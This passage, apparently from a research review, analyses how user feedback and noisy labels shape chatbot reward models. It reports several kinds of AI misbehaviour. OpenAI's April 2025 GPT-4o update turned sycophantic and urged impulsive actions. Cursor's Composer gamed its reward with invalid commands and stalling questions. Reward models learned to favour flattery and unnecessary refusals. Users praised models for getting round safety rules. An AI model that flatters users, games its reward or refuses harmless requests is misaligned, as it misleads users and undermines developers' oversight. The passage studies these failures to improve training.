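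The 28% increase in the live test is ambiguous for the same reason. A message that ends with "sending love!" invites a heart in return, whether or not it is better. Han and colleagues reported the effect on hearts but not on whether people kept using the assistant, so the test doesn't show how much of the increase came from greater satisfaction. They call hearts a proxy for satisfaction. They considered their reward model useful only for tone and style because it was poor at distinguishing factual responses from non-factual ones.

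The yes-or-no format of the labels seems to do little harm by itself. The same researchers took Anthropic's dataset of comparisons, kept one response from each pair at random, and labelled it good or bad according to whether the annotator had preferred it. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between two responses than one trained on the full comparisons. Researchers could therefore train a good reward model on hearts and thumbs if people gave them for the quality of the response in front of them.

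### Four biases in Meta's character chatbots

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a different Meta product, in which people chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team wanted to get more people to chat, and to get them to chat more. The main reward came from comparisons by trained annotators. The team also trained models to predict whether users would react to a response with a heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, write feedback, or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

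In a small study, the predictions for thumbs-up and for continuing agreed closely with the annotator-based reward model. The team still concluded that such predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, because of four biases:

- Delayed thumbs. Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question, and give it to the final answer instead. The reward model then favours a long answer over a question that would have made the answer better.
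- Thumbs at the end of a chat. Users tend to react as they leave, when both sides are exchanging thanks and good wishes, so the reward model favours flattery.
- Rates that vary by kind of task. The ratio of positive to negative labels differs between, for example, romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can predict many labels correctly by recognising the task, without assessing the response.
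- Carry-over from earlier turns. The reward models relied too much on how satisfied the user already seemed and too little on the latest response.

Nie and colleagues give no figures for the size of these biases, but two of them match the pattern in hearts, which clustered at the ends of conversations and in companionship chats. All four biases can arise even when users are careful. When someone gives a thumbs-up after a long, useful exchange, for example, the error comes from the developer's assumption that it refers only to the last message.

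The biases also differ in how directly they affect training. A developer who compares several responses to the same prompt can ignore anything that raises all their scores equally, such as the kind of task or the user's earlier mood. These factors still do harm indirectly, because a reward model that relies on them may learn little about quality. A preference for flattery does more direct damage, since it raises the scores of flattering responses over others.

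The team kept the predictions for thumbs-up and continuing, but only to help select training examples. The chatbot wrote several responses to each prompt, the reward models scored them, and the best became an example to imitate if its score was high enough. This method chooses among responses that existing models give, whereas reinforcement learning keeps moving the model towards higher scores and so can reach kinds of response on which the reward model has no data.

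A reward model trained on users' conversations scored the responses of the team's twelfth version higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, active users chatted 2.9% less. Nie and colleagues cite this failure as another reason not to train directly on user signals. It is weak evidence about those signals in particular, because annotators' preferences supplied most of the reward. It does show that a developer can over-optimize a chatbot against a reward model, whatever the source of the reward model's labels.

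The labels may not cause every unwanted behavior either. In another experiment, the team removed emojis from the reward model's input so it couldn't reward them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, which the team attributes to the chatbot copying and exaggerating the style of earlier turns. The repeated goodbyes on Meta AI may have grown in a similar way from a single goodbye earlier in the conversation.

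### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure involving user feedback was an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

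The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour agreeable responses and so "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy. It also saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

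OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and doesn't claim that the thumbs data alone caused the problem. It doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs reward, so how much that reward contributed is unknown. The company still considered the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Before the release, the company tested the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. But people who give agreeable answers a thumbs-up in training will probably do the same in a test, a weakness that InstructGPT's evaluation shared.

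Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, which OpenAI's release process did not test for. OpenAI weighed the experts' vague unease against good results from users and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when tests with users look good.

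This is evidence in favour of experts, but it is only one case, and we know about it because the release went wrong. We can't tell from the account how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless.

Even a small bias in the ratings would have favoured flattery, though random clicking would not. Suppose that 90% of the people who rate a flattering answer give it a thumbs-up, against 85% for an honest one. With 100 ratings of each, the difference could easily be chance, but with 100,000 of each it could hardly be, and a model trained on the ratings will learn to flatter. ChatGPT's large number of users would therefore have made the problem worse by averaging out the noise that might have hidden the bias.

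Some of this bias may be genuine preference, since people are entitled to enjoy a friendlier chatbot. That defence is weaker for answers that encourage impulsive decisions, because users rate those answers before they experience the consequences.

### Code that users keep

Programmers often find out quickly whether an answer works. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company behind the coding tool Cursor trains its own model, Composer, on what users do with the model's suggestions. The company can collect responses, retrain the model, test it and release a new version in about five hours. In a live test, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The new version was also about 10% faster, which may have pleased users by itself. The company gives no margins of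 error.

A code edit that the user keeps is better evidence of quality than a heart reaction, because the user has usually had a chance to run the code. But the model still learned to exploit gaps in the reward. The company initially discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command. The model then began to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. The company fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

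Later, the model began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Thumbs ratings instead led Meta's reward models to undervalue clarifying questions. Both problems came from how the developer treated responses that drew no clear verdict. Jackson and colleagues were able to notice the problem and change the reward only because they were monitoring the number of edits, which was falling.

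### Complaints and praise in replies

Users can explain in a reply what is wrong with an answer, which they cannot do with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Researchers study replies mostly in two public collections of chatbot conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, where many visitors are there to test the models. WildChat comes from people who received free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations, and is closer to everyday use.

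Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sorted users' messages into praise, four kinds of complaint, and messages with no feedback. Users could complain by rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, correcting it, or asking for something missing. Two of the researchers labelled some of the same conversations and reached a kappa of 0.74 for whether a message contained praise, a complaint or neither, so people can recognise feedback fairly consistently under shared guidelines.

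However, estimates of how often users give feedback vary widely with the guidelines used to label it. Liu, Zhang and Choi found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of 34 WildChat conversations. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, had a language model sort 10,000 follow-up messages from the same collection and found complaints in 17%, praise in 1% and no explicit feedback in the other 82%.

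Most of this gap probably comes from different definitions. If a user asks for a chart and then asks the chatbot to label the y-axis, Liu and colleagues count the second message as a complaint about the first answer. Peng and colleagues treat relevant follow-up questions as a sign of engagement, and count some of them as mild approval. Similar messages can therefore lower an answer's score in one dataset and raise it in another, even if nobody has misread them.

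Using software to identify feedback messages adds errors. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that people had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback. Newer models would probably do better.

In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to continue. The praise was sincere enough from the user's point of view, but a developer who trained on it would reward unsafe answers.

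### Does training on complaints help?

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They took 20,000 conversations from each collection and had GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most of the original chatbots, write a new answer to each request whose first answer had drawn a complaint. GPT-4o-mini was given either the request alone or the request with the first answer and the complaint. They then trained two small models on the new answers and had GPT-4 score the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users.

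| Model and source of complaints | MT-Bench, complaint hidden | MT-Bench, complaint shown | WildBench, complaint hidden | WildBench, complaint shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved three of the four results on MT-Bench and worsened all four on WildBench. One explanation the researchers offer is that WildBench requests are clearer. The training teaches a model to include things that earlier users asked for only afterwards, which may make it follow clear instructions less closely. Even an accurate complaint may reflect only one person's needs. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan, a model trained on the corrected answer learns to give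 vegan recipes to people who never asked for one.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that feedback is more useful than such results suggest, and that LLM judges miss the benefit. They used a language model to filter out personal requests like the vegan one, keeping the about 48% of complaints that should apply to anyone asking the same question. They then had a large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revise the faulty answers, with and without seeing the complaint.

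They did this for 1,000 real complaints. They also took good answers to 500 difficult questions, planted errors in them, such as a reversed condition in a program, and wrote simulated complaints saying how to fix each error. Another language model checked whether each revision had dealt with the complaint:

| | Repaired without the complaint | Repaired with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86% | 96% |
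| Planted errors, small model | 49% | 81% |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% |

An LLM judge then compared the two revisions of each answer without seeing the complaint. For real complaints, the judge preferred the large model's uninformed revision 55% of the time and the informed one 33% of the time. Even in the 215 cases where only the informed revision had passed the check, the judge chose it 34% of the time.

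The evidence against LLM judges is strong for the planted errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared the automatic check with a person's verdicts on 94 revisions and found a kappa of 0.81, so the check was mostly reliable. When only the large model's informed revision had repaired the error, the judge chose that revision 55% of the time. Yet it almost always chose the correct answer over the corrupted one when the rest of the text was the same. Uninformed revisions contained more changes of style, and the judge apparently gave these too much weight.

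The evidence is much weaker for real complaints. The increases from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53% depend on an automatic check, which agreed only weakly with a person's verdicts on 63 revisions (kappa 0.24). The check marked about 60% of revisions as repaired across the four-way comparison of models and conditions. If the person also marked about 60% as repaired, a kappa of 0.24 would mean that the two agreed on about 64% of revisions, compared with 52% by chance.

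Random errors in the check would make the two conditions look more alike, so the real benefit could be larger than the table shows. But the check was whether a revision addressed the complaint, and only one of the two revisions was written with the complaint in view. A revision that repeats the complaint's wording without fixing the fault might pass. The researchers acknowledge that addressing a complaint doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The low agreement also makes the 34% figure less reliable, because some of the revisions that the judge was supposed to prefer may not have fixed anything.

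The study also involved no training. It shows that a model can use a complaint to fix the answer the user complained about, whereas Liu and colleagues tested whether complaints improve answers to other people's questions. Their benchmarks used GPT-4 as the judge, so some of the losses on WildBench could reflect GPT-4's bias toward polished answers, but nobody has measured how much.

Benchmarks with checkable answers avoid this problem. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations without sorting the replies into praise and complaints. For each word of a past answer, they compared the probability that the model gives it before and after reading the user's next message:

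signal for a word = log [P(word, given the conversation and the user's reply) / P(word, given the conversation alone)]

Training makes words with a positive signal more likely and words with a negative signal less likely. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, receives a full sentence, and repeats that they wanted one word. Given this reply, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability, so training discourages them. An unrelated next message should barely change the probabilities, so it should have little effect.

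The trained models did better on most benchmarks. The share of checkable instructions they followed rose by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points, and their scores on a knowledge test changed by −0.1 to +0.8 points. These gains don't depend on an LLM judge, but they are small. The largest gain, 8.2 points for one model, came on a benchmark that uses an LLM judge.

### Reward models trained on replies

Peng and colleagues used replies to train a reward model. A language model sorted WildChat replies into five levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction. The researchers discarded the neutral level and kept about 186,000 examples. They trained a model to estimate the probability that a user's satisfaction exceeds each level, and combined the estimates into a score from 1 to 4:

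score = 1 + P(level above 1) + P(level above 2) + P(level above 3)

On one popular benchmark, the larger of their two reward models, with 8 billion parameters, scored 86.0%, lower than most of the eight conventional models trained on comparisons, which scored 84.8% to 95.1%. On a test designed to expose a preference for style over substance, it scored 69.7%, higher than the best conventional model's 62.8%. The heart-based reward model had the opposite strengths. One likely reason is that people complain when an answer doesn't work but give hearts to messages that make them feel good.

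The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B by having the reward model pick the best and worst of eight answers to each prompt. Llama's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model picked the answers. The gains included mathematics problems with known answers, so they can't all come from answers that merely score well with an LLM judge.

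Peng and colleagues also found that when datasets were the same size, reward models trained on data from ten times as many users were consistently better. One would expect this if users have their own habits, such as complaining about long answers, because each user's habits matter less when no one supplies much of the data.

Other habits are widespread. People often complain when a chatbot refuses an improper request, even if the refusal is right. The researchers had a language model look for such complaints, and it corrected only about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the dataset. Random errors at that rate would cost about 1% of the information in the labels. These errors all concerned the same kind of answer, and the effect on the smaller reward model was large:

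| | With the corrections | Without the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers a refusal when the request is improper | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Prefers a helpful answer when the request is harmless | 72.0% | 97.0% |

The corrections made the reward model far better at handling improper requests, but it then favoured an unnecessary refusal in 28% of the harmless cases. Without them, it had favoured compliance almost regardless of the request. The size of the effect is uncertain, because leaving out an unrelated step that added more positive examples also lowered the first figure, to 68.3%. A developer who checked 100 random labels would most likely have found none of the 572, and would need to look specifically at complaints about refusals to find them.

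## Training experiments with noisy and cleaned feedback

The most direct way to find out how much noise harms a model is to change the labels, train on them and measure the resulting model, as Peng and colleagues did with complaints about refusals. Some of the earliest experiments of this kind were in machine translation, where researchers can compare a model's output with a person's translation instead of collecting more human judgments.

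### Star ratings from eBay customers

eBay translates product titles automatically. Customers on its Spanish site could hover over a title, see the English original and give the translation one to five stars. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, tested whether 148,000 of these ratings, on 69,412 titles, could improve a translation model. Training made translations with above-average ratings more likely and the others less likely.

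The researchers ran two controls. In one, they shuffled the ratings so that each translation received another translation's score. In the other, they replaced the customers' ratings with simulated ones that measured how closely each translation matched a reference translation. They scored the trained models with BLEU, which measures word and phrase overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

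| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None on eBay titles | 28.4 |
| Customers' ratings | 28.2 |
| Customers' ratings, shuffled | 28.2 |
| Simulated ratings | 30.2 |
| Simulated ratings, shuffled | 28.2 |
| Imitating all the rated translations | 34.5 |
| Imitating those with five stars | 34.4 |
| Imitating a random selection of the same size | 34.2 |

The customers' ratings were no more useful than random numbers. In the last three rows, imitating five-star translations raised the score by six points, but imitating a random selection raised it almost as much. The model benefited from seeing eBay titles, and the ratings added nothing measurable. Without the random selection for comparison, a developer could easily have credited the ratings with the gain.

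The simulated ratings show that the method can learn from a good signal. They probably exaggerate how much perfect customer ratings would have helped, because the simulation used a version of BLEU, which was also the test measure. Even so, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, a 2020 paper, cites the eBay ratings as a case where noise may have prevented learning completely.

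Noise may be only part of the problem. Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again, and their average ratings did not correlate with the customers' (−0.05). The annotators also hardly agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.12), which would have hidden part of any real correlation. Three more annotators reviewed 2,000 customer ratings and accepted 42% of them by majority, mostly the high ones. That sample was balanced across ratings, whereas half of all the titles had five stars, so the annotators would probably have accepted a larger share of the full dataset.

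The low ratings were the hardest to explain. Customers gave the translated title of a packet of bean seeds an average of one star, while the annotators gave it 4.66. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that customers may have been rating the photo, the product or the sale; if so, more ratings would not have helped.

The customers' searches were more useful than their ratings. Customers had a reason to choose their search words carefully, which they didn't have when rating a translation. Someone who typed "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) might click on a title that translated "lock" as "cerradura", and the query shows which word the customer would have used. Rewarding the model for using words from the queries raised the share of query words in its titles from 63% to 68%. BLEU rose only from 34.4 to 34.5, so here too most of the improvement over the original model came from training on eBay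 titles.

### Sixteen students and 800 translations

The eBay ratings were disappointing, so Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) ran a second study under controlled conditions, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. Sixteen university students scored 800 German-to-English translations of talks on a scale of 1 to 5, and 14 students compared the same translations in pairs.

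Individual judgments were noisy in both formats. Agreement between students (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.23 for scores and 0.24 for comparisons. Adjusting for each student's severity raised the alpha for scores to 0.28. Students agreed with their own earlier judgments somewhat more when comparing (0.51) than when scoring (0.40), but the difference could be due to chance.

The researchers then trained reward models on the average scores, or on the share of students who preferred each translation. They tested how well each model predicted the amount of editing new translations needed to match a reference. They also repeated the training using judgments from only the most self-consistent students.

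| Labels | Alpha between students | Estimated reliability of the average | Reward model's correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, all 16 students | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Scores, 8 students | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Comparisons, all 14 students | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Comparisons, 5 students | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.13 |

The third column shows the estimated reliability of the averages, calculated with the standard formula and assuming that every student judged every translation. These estimates may explain why filtering did so little. Dropping half of the scorers nearly doubled alpha but also halved the number of scores in each average, so the average was hardly more reliable. For comparisons, the average of five consistent students was probably less reliable than the average of all 14.

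Finally, the researchers used the reward models to train a translation model. Its BLEU score rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the reward model trained on scores and to 27.8 with the one trained on comparisons. Filtering the scorers left the result at 28.1. With simulated ratings, which contain no human error, the results were 28.2 for scores and 27.8 for comparisons.

Human noise appeared to make almost no difference to the results, but this could be because the reward models trained on human and simulated ratings shared much of their data. To stop the models from memorising the students' few labels, the researchers drew about four-fifths of the training batches from 90,000 other translations with simulated ratings. They report no run with those translations alone, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the students' ratings.

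The students who scored translations gave about 16,000 scores in all, roughly a ninth as many as the eBay customers, but each translation had about 16 scores instead of two. The students also had instructions and knew that they were judging translations. The studies used different texts and training methods, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference.

### Flipping labels on purpose

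Pan and colleagues tested their two methods, SelectiveRM and CleanRM, by deliberately reversing some labels, so that they knew exactly which ones were wrong. They used the three datasets of scored responses that Cleanlab had rated as fairly clean. Each label is either high or low, and they left the test labels unchanged.

SelectiveRM assumes that similar texts should have similar labels. It works in four steps:

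1. A language model converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers, so that similar texts are close together.
2. The method calculates the cost of matching each label to each of the reward model's predictions.
3. It finds the cheapest overall matching but leaves some labels out. If the developer expects 20% of labels to be wrong, it matches 80%.
4. The reward model learns from the matched labels, and the process repeats.

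The cost of matching the label of text i to the prediction for text j is

cost = distance between text i and text j + mismatch between the label of i and the prediction for j

A label that contradicts the predictions for all similar texts is expensive to match, so the method tends to leave it out. Pan and colleagues flipped 20% of labels at random and trained a small network on top of an existing Llama 3 reward model. R² is the share of the variation in the correct labels that the predictions explain:

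| Dataset | R², ordinary training | R², SelectiveRM | Average error, ordinary training | Average error, SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

These gains may have little effect on which response scores higher. Random flips pull predictions towards 0.5, as they shrink the gaps in a Bradley–Terry fit. At a flip rate of 20%, a model trained the ordinary way learns to predict 0.8 instead of 1 and 0.2 instead of 0, so its predictions are off by 0.2 even if it ranks every response correctly. The average errors in the table differ by 0.17 to 0.20, so most of the improvement could come from undoing this shrinkage. Pan and colleagues don't report how often each model ranks two responses correctly, which would show whether the rankings improved.

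SelectiveRM's scores fell only slightly as more labels were flipped. On PKU-SafeRLHF, R² was 0.79 with 5% of labels flipped and 0.77 with 20%. There are no matching figures for ordinary training at the lower rates or with unflipped labels, so the results don't show how much damage a small number of flips does.

CleanRM, which needs a small set of clean labels, estimates two error rates for each text: μ, the chance that a good response gets a low label, and ν, the chance that a bad response gets a high one. It then replaces each label (1 for high, 0 for low) with a corrected value:

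corrected label = (label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

Suppose that good responses get a low label 30% of the time (μ = 0.3) and bad responses get a high label 10% of the time (ν = 0.1). The correction changes a high label to 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 and a low label to −0.1 / 0.6 = −0.17. The corrected labels then average 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. The method chooses error rates that make the corrected labels resemble the clean labels of similar texts, then adjusts the training loss in the same way.

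Unlike a majority vote, this correction can work even when most annotators are wrong. If 70% of crowdworkers approve of bad answers with invented statutes (ν = 0.7) and 10% reject good answers of the same kind (μ = 0.1), the corrected labels for a bad answer still average 0, the correct value. But the clean set has to include some answers with invented statutes, and whoever labeled them must have noticed the invention. The corrected values also become extreme (1.5 for an approval and −3.5 for a rejection), so small errors in the estimated rates do more harm.

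To test CleanRM, Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the labels clean and flipped some of the rest. The chance of a flip depended on how a model trained on the clean labels had scored the text.

| R² on correct labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Correction with one error rate for all texts | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
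| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The negative figure means that the model trained the ordinary way predicted worse than giving every text the average label. Correcting with a single error rate should undo any uniform shrinkage, so the gain from the second row to the fourth probably comes from estimating which texts are mislabelled. In a separate test with average flip rates from 5% to 20%, CleanRM's R² stayed above 0.47 on UltraFeedback and above 0.80 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

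The comparison does not include a reward model trained on only the clean 5%. With that baseline, a developer who already has a clean set could tell whether the noisy labels are worth using.

Both papers also used the reward models to train language models, then tested these on 2,000 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. An LLM judge counted the safe responses:

| Flips | Language model | Ordinary reward model | SelectiveRM | CleanRM |
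|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7% | 74.5% | – |
| Random | LLaMA2-7B | 95.3% | 96.5% | – |
| Dependent on the text | Qwen3-8B | 66.5% | 72.7% | 79.4% |
| Dependent on the text | LLaMA3.1-8B | 52.2% | 64.8% | 69.6% |

The gains with random flips are small enough that chance could explain them. The gains are much larger when the flips depended on the text, as the theory predicts, though the language models also differed. The judge counted any refusal as safe, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. Neither paper tested whether the models still answered harmless requests, and Peng and colleagues' corrections had made their reward model favour some unnecessary refusals.

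The text-dependent flips are closer to human error than the random ones because they are more common for some texts than others, but they depend only on a model's score for the text. People make mistakes for particular reasons, such as a citation that looks real. If those mistakes affect a whole group of similar texts, SelectiveRM's assumption would lead it to discard correct labels. For example, if most crowdworkers were fooled by answers with invented statutes, their labels would agree with each other, and the method would discard the correct label from the one person who checked. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when errors follow a consistent pattern.

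### Six causes of unreliable labels

Researchers who flip labels artificially also learn nothing about the mistakes already in a dataset. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) make this point in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* about an earlier experiment by Gao and colleagues, who had added noise to a dataset to see how it affected training. Yeh and colleagues instead looked for existing errors in HH-RLHF, the comparisons Bai and colleagues had collected from crowdworkers.

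The researchers had eight leading reward models score both responses in each comparison. All eight agreed with the crowdworker's label on 37% of comparisons, one to three agreed on 19%, and none agreed on 7%. The researchers sampled 40 comparisons from each of four levels of agreement and had three new annotators judge them and explain their choices. Unlike the original crowdworkers, these annotators could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad.

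The researchers then sorted three kinds of problem case by cause:

| Cause | All eight models and the new annotators opposed the label | Both responses were bad | The new annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| A question of taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful advice in both responses | 9% | 39% | 0% |
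| False or irrelevant content in both | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Only the first cause is plainly an error. In one example, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the crowdworker preferred the answer that suggested asking the dog. When people have different tastes or criteria, they often genuinely disagree, for example about whether a chatbot should answer at once or first ask for details. The last two causes come from the form of the question. For example, a crowdworker who had to choose between two ways to cheat in an exam had no good option.

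The researchers therefore cleaned the dataset by reversing labels that all eight models disagreed with. They kept comparisons that seemed to depend on taste or criteria, and removed harmlessness comparisons where only one to three models agreed with the label, because many of these had two bad responses. Based on the shares they report, about 7% of the dataset's labels were reversed and about 8% of its comparisons were removed.

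Reversing every label in the first group is a blunt remedy. Yeh and colleagues justify it by saying that 64% of human mistakes fall in that group, but their table shows instead that 64% of the problem cases they examined in the group were mistakes. The percentages in that column fit 33 cases, 21 of them clear mistakes, so about half of the 40 labels they sampled would be clear mistakes. Many of the other reversals would probably do little good or harm, because neither response was clearly better.

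Llama 3 8B was trained separately on the original and the cleaned data with direct preference optimization. GPT-4o judged the model trained on cleaned data at least as good as the other on 77% of 100 prompts. With three other training methods, the figures were 71% to 73%. These percentages include ties, so they overstate how often cleaning helped.

The reward models used for cleaning may also share preferences with the judge, GPT-4o. Yeh and colleagues describe such models as typically trained on datasets like UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. Cleaning may therefore have moved the labels closer to GPT-4's preferences, and GPT-4o would then rate models trained on those labels higher. A blind comparison by people would have been a better test.

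In a second result, the original model predicted 72% of test labels correctly and the model trained on cleaned data predicted 83%. However, they appear to have had different test sets, one original and one cleaned, and this difference could account for almost the entire gain. Suppose a single model gets 72 of 100 original labels right and agrees with the eight reward models on the seven labels that cleaning reverses. Reversing those labels makes it right on 79. If cleaning also removes eight comparisons on which it was right half the time, it is right on 75 of the remaining 92, or about 82%.

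*Clean First, Align Later* (2025) groups 13 other cleaning methods by whether they find suspect labels with an LLM judge, a reward model or simpler rules. Each method then treats those labels, for example by deleting or reversing them. Deletion is safer when the detector is often wrong, because reversing a correct label adds an error to the data, while deleting it only removes a correct label.

Yeh and colleagues also suggest using the reward models while collecting labels. Annotators could recheck their choice when every model disagrees with it, and a developer could assign more people to comparisons where the models disagree with each other. In both cases, a person would decide whether the label or the models are wrong.

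### People and models curating together

For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues used this kind of collaboration on a much larger scale. They started with 40 million comparisons from public datasets and kept 26 million. The first stage ran for eight rounds:

1. Annotators check a set of comparisons and correct their labels.
2. A reward model trained on the data so far predicts the annotators' labels. For each wrong prediction, the researchers retrieve up to eight similar comparisons from the unchecked pool. For correct predictions, they retrieve fewer the more confident the model was.
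3. Several language models label the retrieved comparisons, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts, and the researchers combine their answers.

The first stage produced about a million comparisons. In the second stage, reward models screened the remaining tens of millions without further human work, and language models rejudged those where the best reward model's prediction differed from the existing label. The best reward model trained on the resulting data has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion.

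In experiments on the first round, curation by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while curation by people raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models similar human-labelled examples added another 0.9 points. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap between them and the annotators may now be smaller.

A further experiment kept the annotators the same and changed their working conditions:

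| What the annotators had | Average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reward model, before curation | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The same annotators' work was worth about eight times as much under the full procedure as when they saw only the text. The exact ratio is uncertain because they worked on a different sample of data in each condition, and reward models trained on these samples before curation differed by up to 0.6 points. Differences between the samples could therefore account for all of the first gain, but the last gain is too large for them to explain.

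The full procedure required annotators to search the web, which needs no legal training, and to have code run instead of judging it by eye. Some of crowdworkers' apparent lack of expertise may therefore be a lack of time, tools or instructions to check answers. Searching takes time, so each label costs more, and it won't help where the answer depends on professional judgment.

Liu and colleagues also reversed labels in the discarded data and added the relabeled examples to the training set, which raised the best model's average from 85.8 to 88.6. The theory of random flips predicts such a gain if most of those labels were wrong.

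### Filtering users by attentiveness

A developer can also decide which people to trust instead of which labels. Cai and Li's check relies on how often a user picks the stronger of two models, which has probability 1/2 + η(p − 1/2). Say that a user does so 60% of the time. This fits many combinations of the user's attentiveness η and the stronger model's win rate p among careful judges, including these two:

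- The user is fully attentive and the models are close: 1/2 + 1 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.6.
- The user reads one comparison in five, clicks at random on the rest, and the stronger model is always better: 1/2 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

The company should keep all of the first user's votes, but most of the second user's are worthless. Collecting more votes won't help the company tell the two users apart, because it can only estimate the product η(p − 1/2) from votes, and that product is 0.1 for both users.

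Outside labels can help separate p from the user's attentiveness, but a few dozen may be too few. If engineers judge 50 comparisons and prefer the stronger model in 35, p could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%, and the user's attentiveness anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.

Comparing users with each other is easier. If two users judge similar questions answered by the same two models, p is the same for both and cancels out:

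η of user 1 / η of user 2 = (share of user 1 − 1/2) / (share of user 2 − 1/2)

The company can therefore rank its users by attentiveness without knowing p, but it needs many votes from each. Distinguishing a 60% user from someone who clicks at random takes about 100 votes, and the average voter on Chatbot Arena had cast fewer than three.

Even with perfect knowledge of attentiveness, filtering doesn't always help. A user with attentiveness η produces a flip rate of (1 − η)/2, so by the theory of random flips each label is worth η² of a fully attentive one. Imagine that half of a company's users are fully attentive and the other half are less so. The table shows the value of the whole dataset, where 1 means that everybody was fully attentive:

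| Attentiveness of the less careful half | Keep everyone | Drop the less careful half | Weight votes by attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
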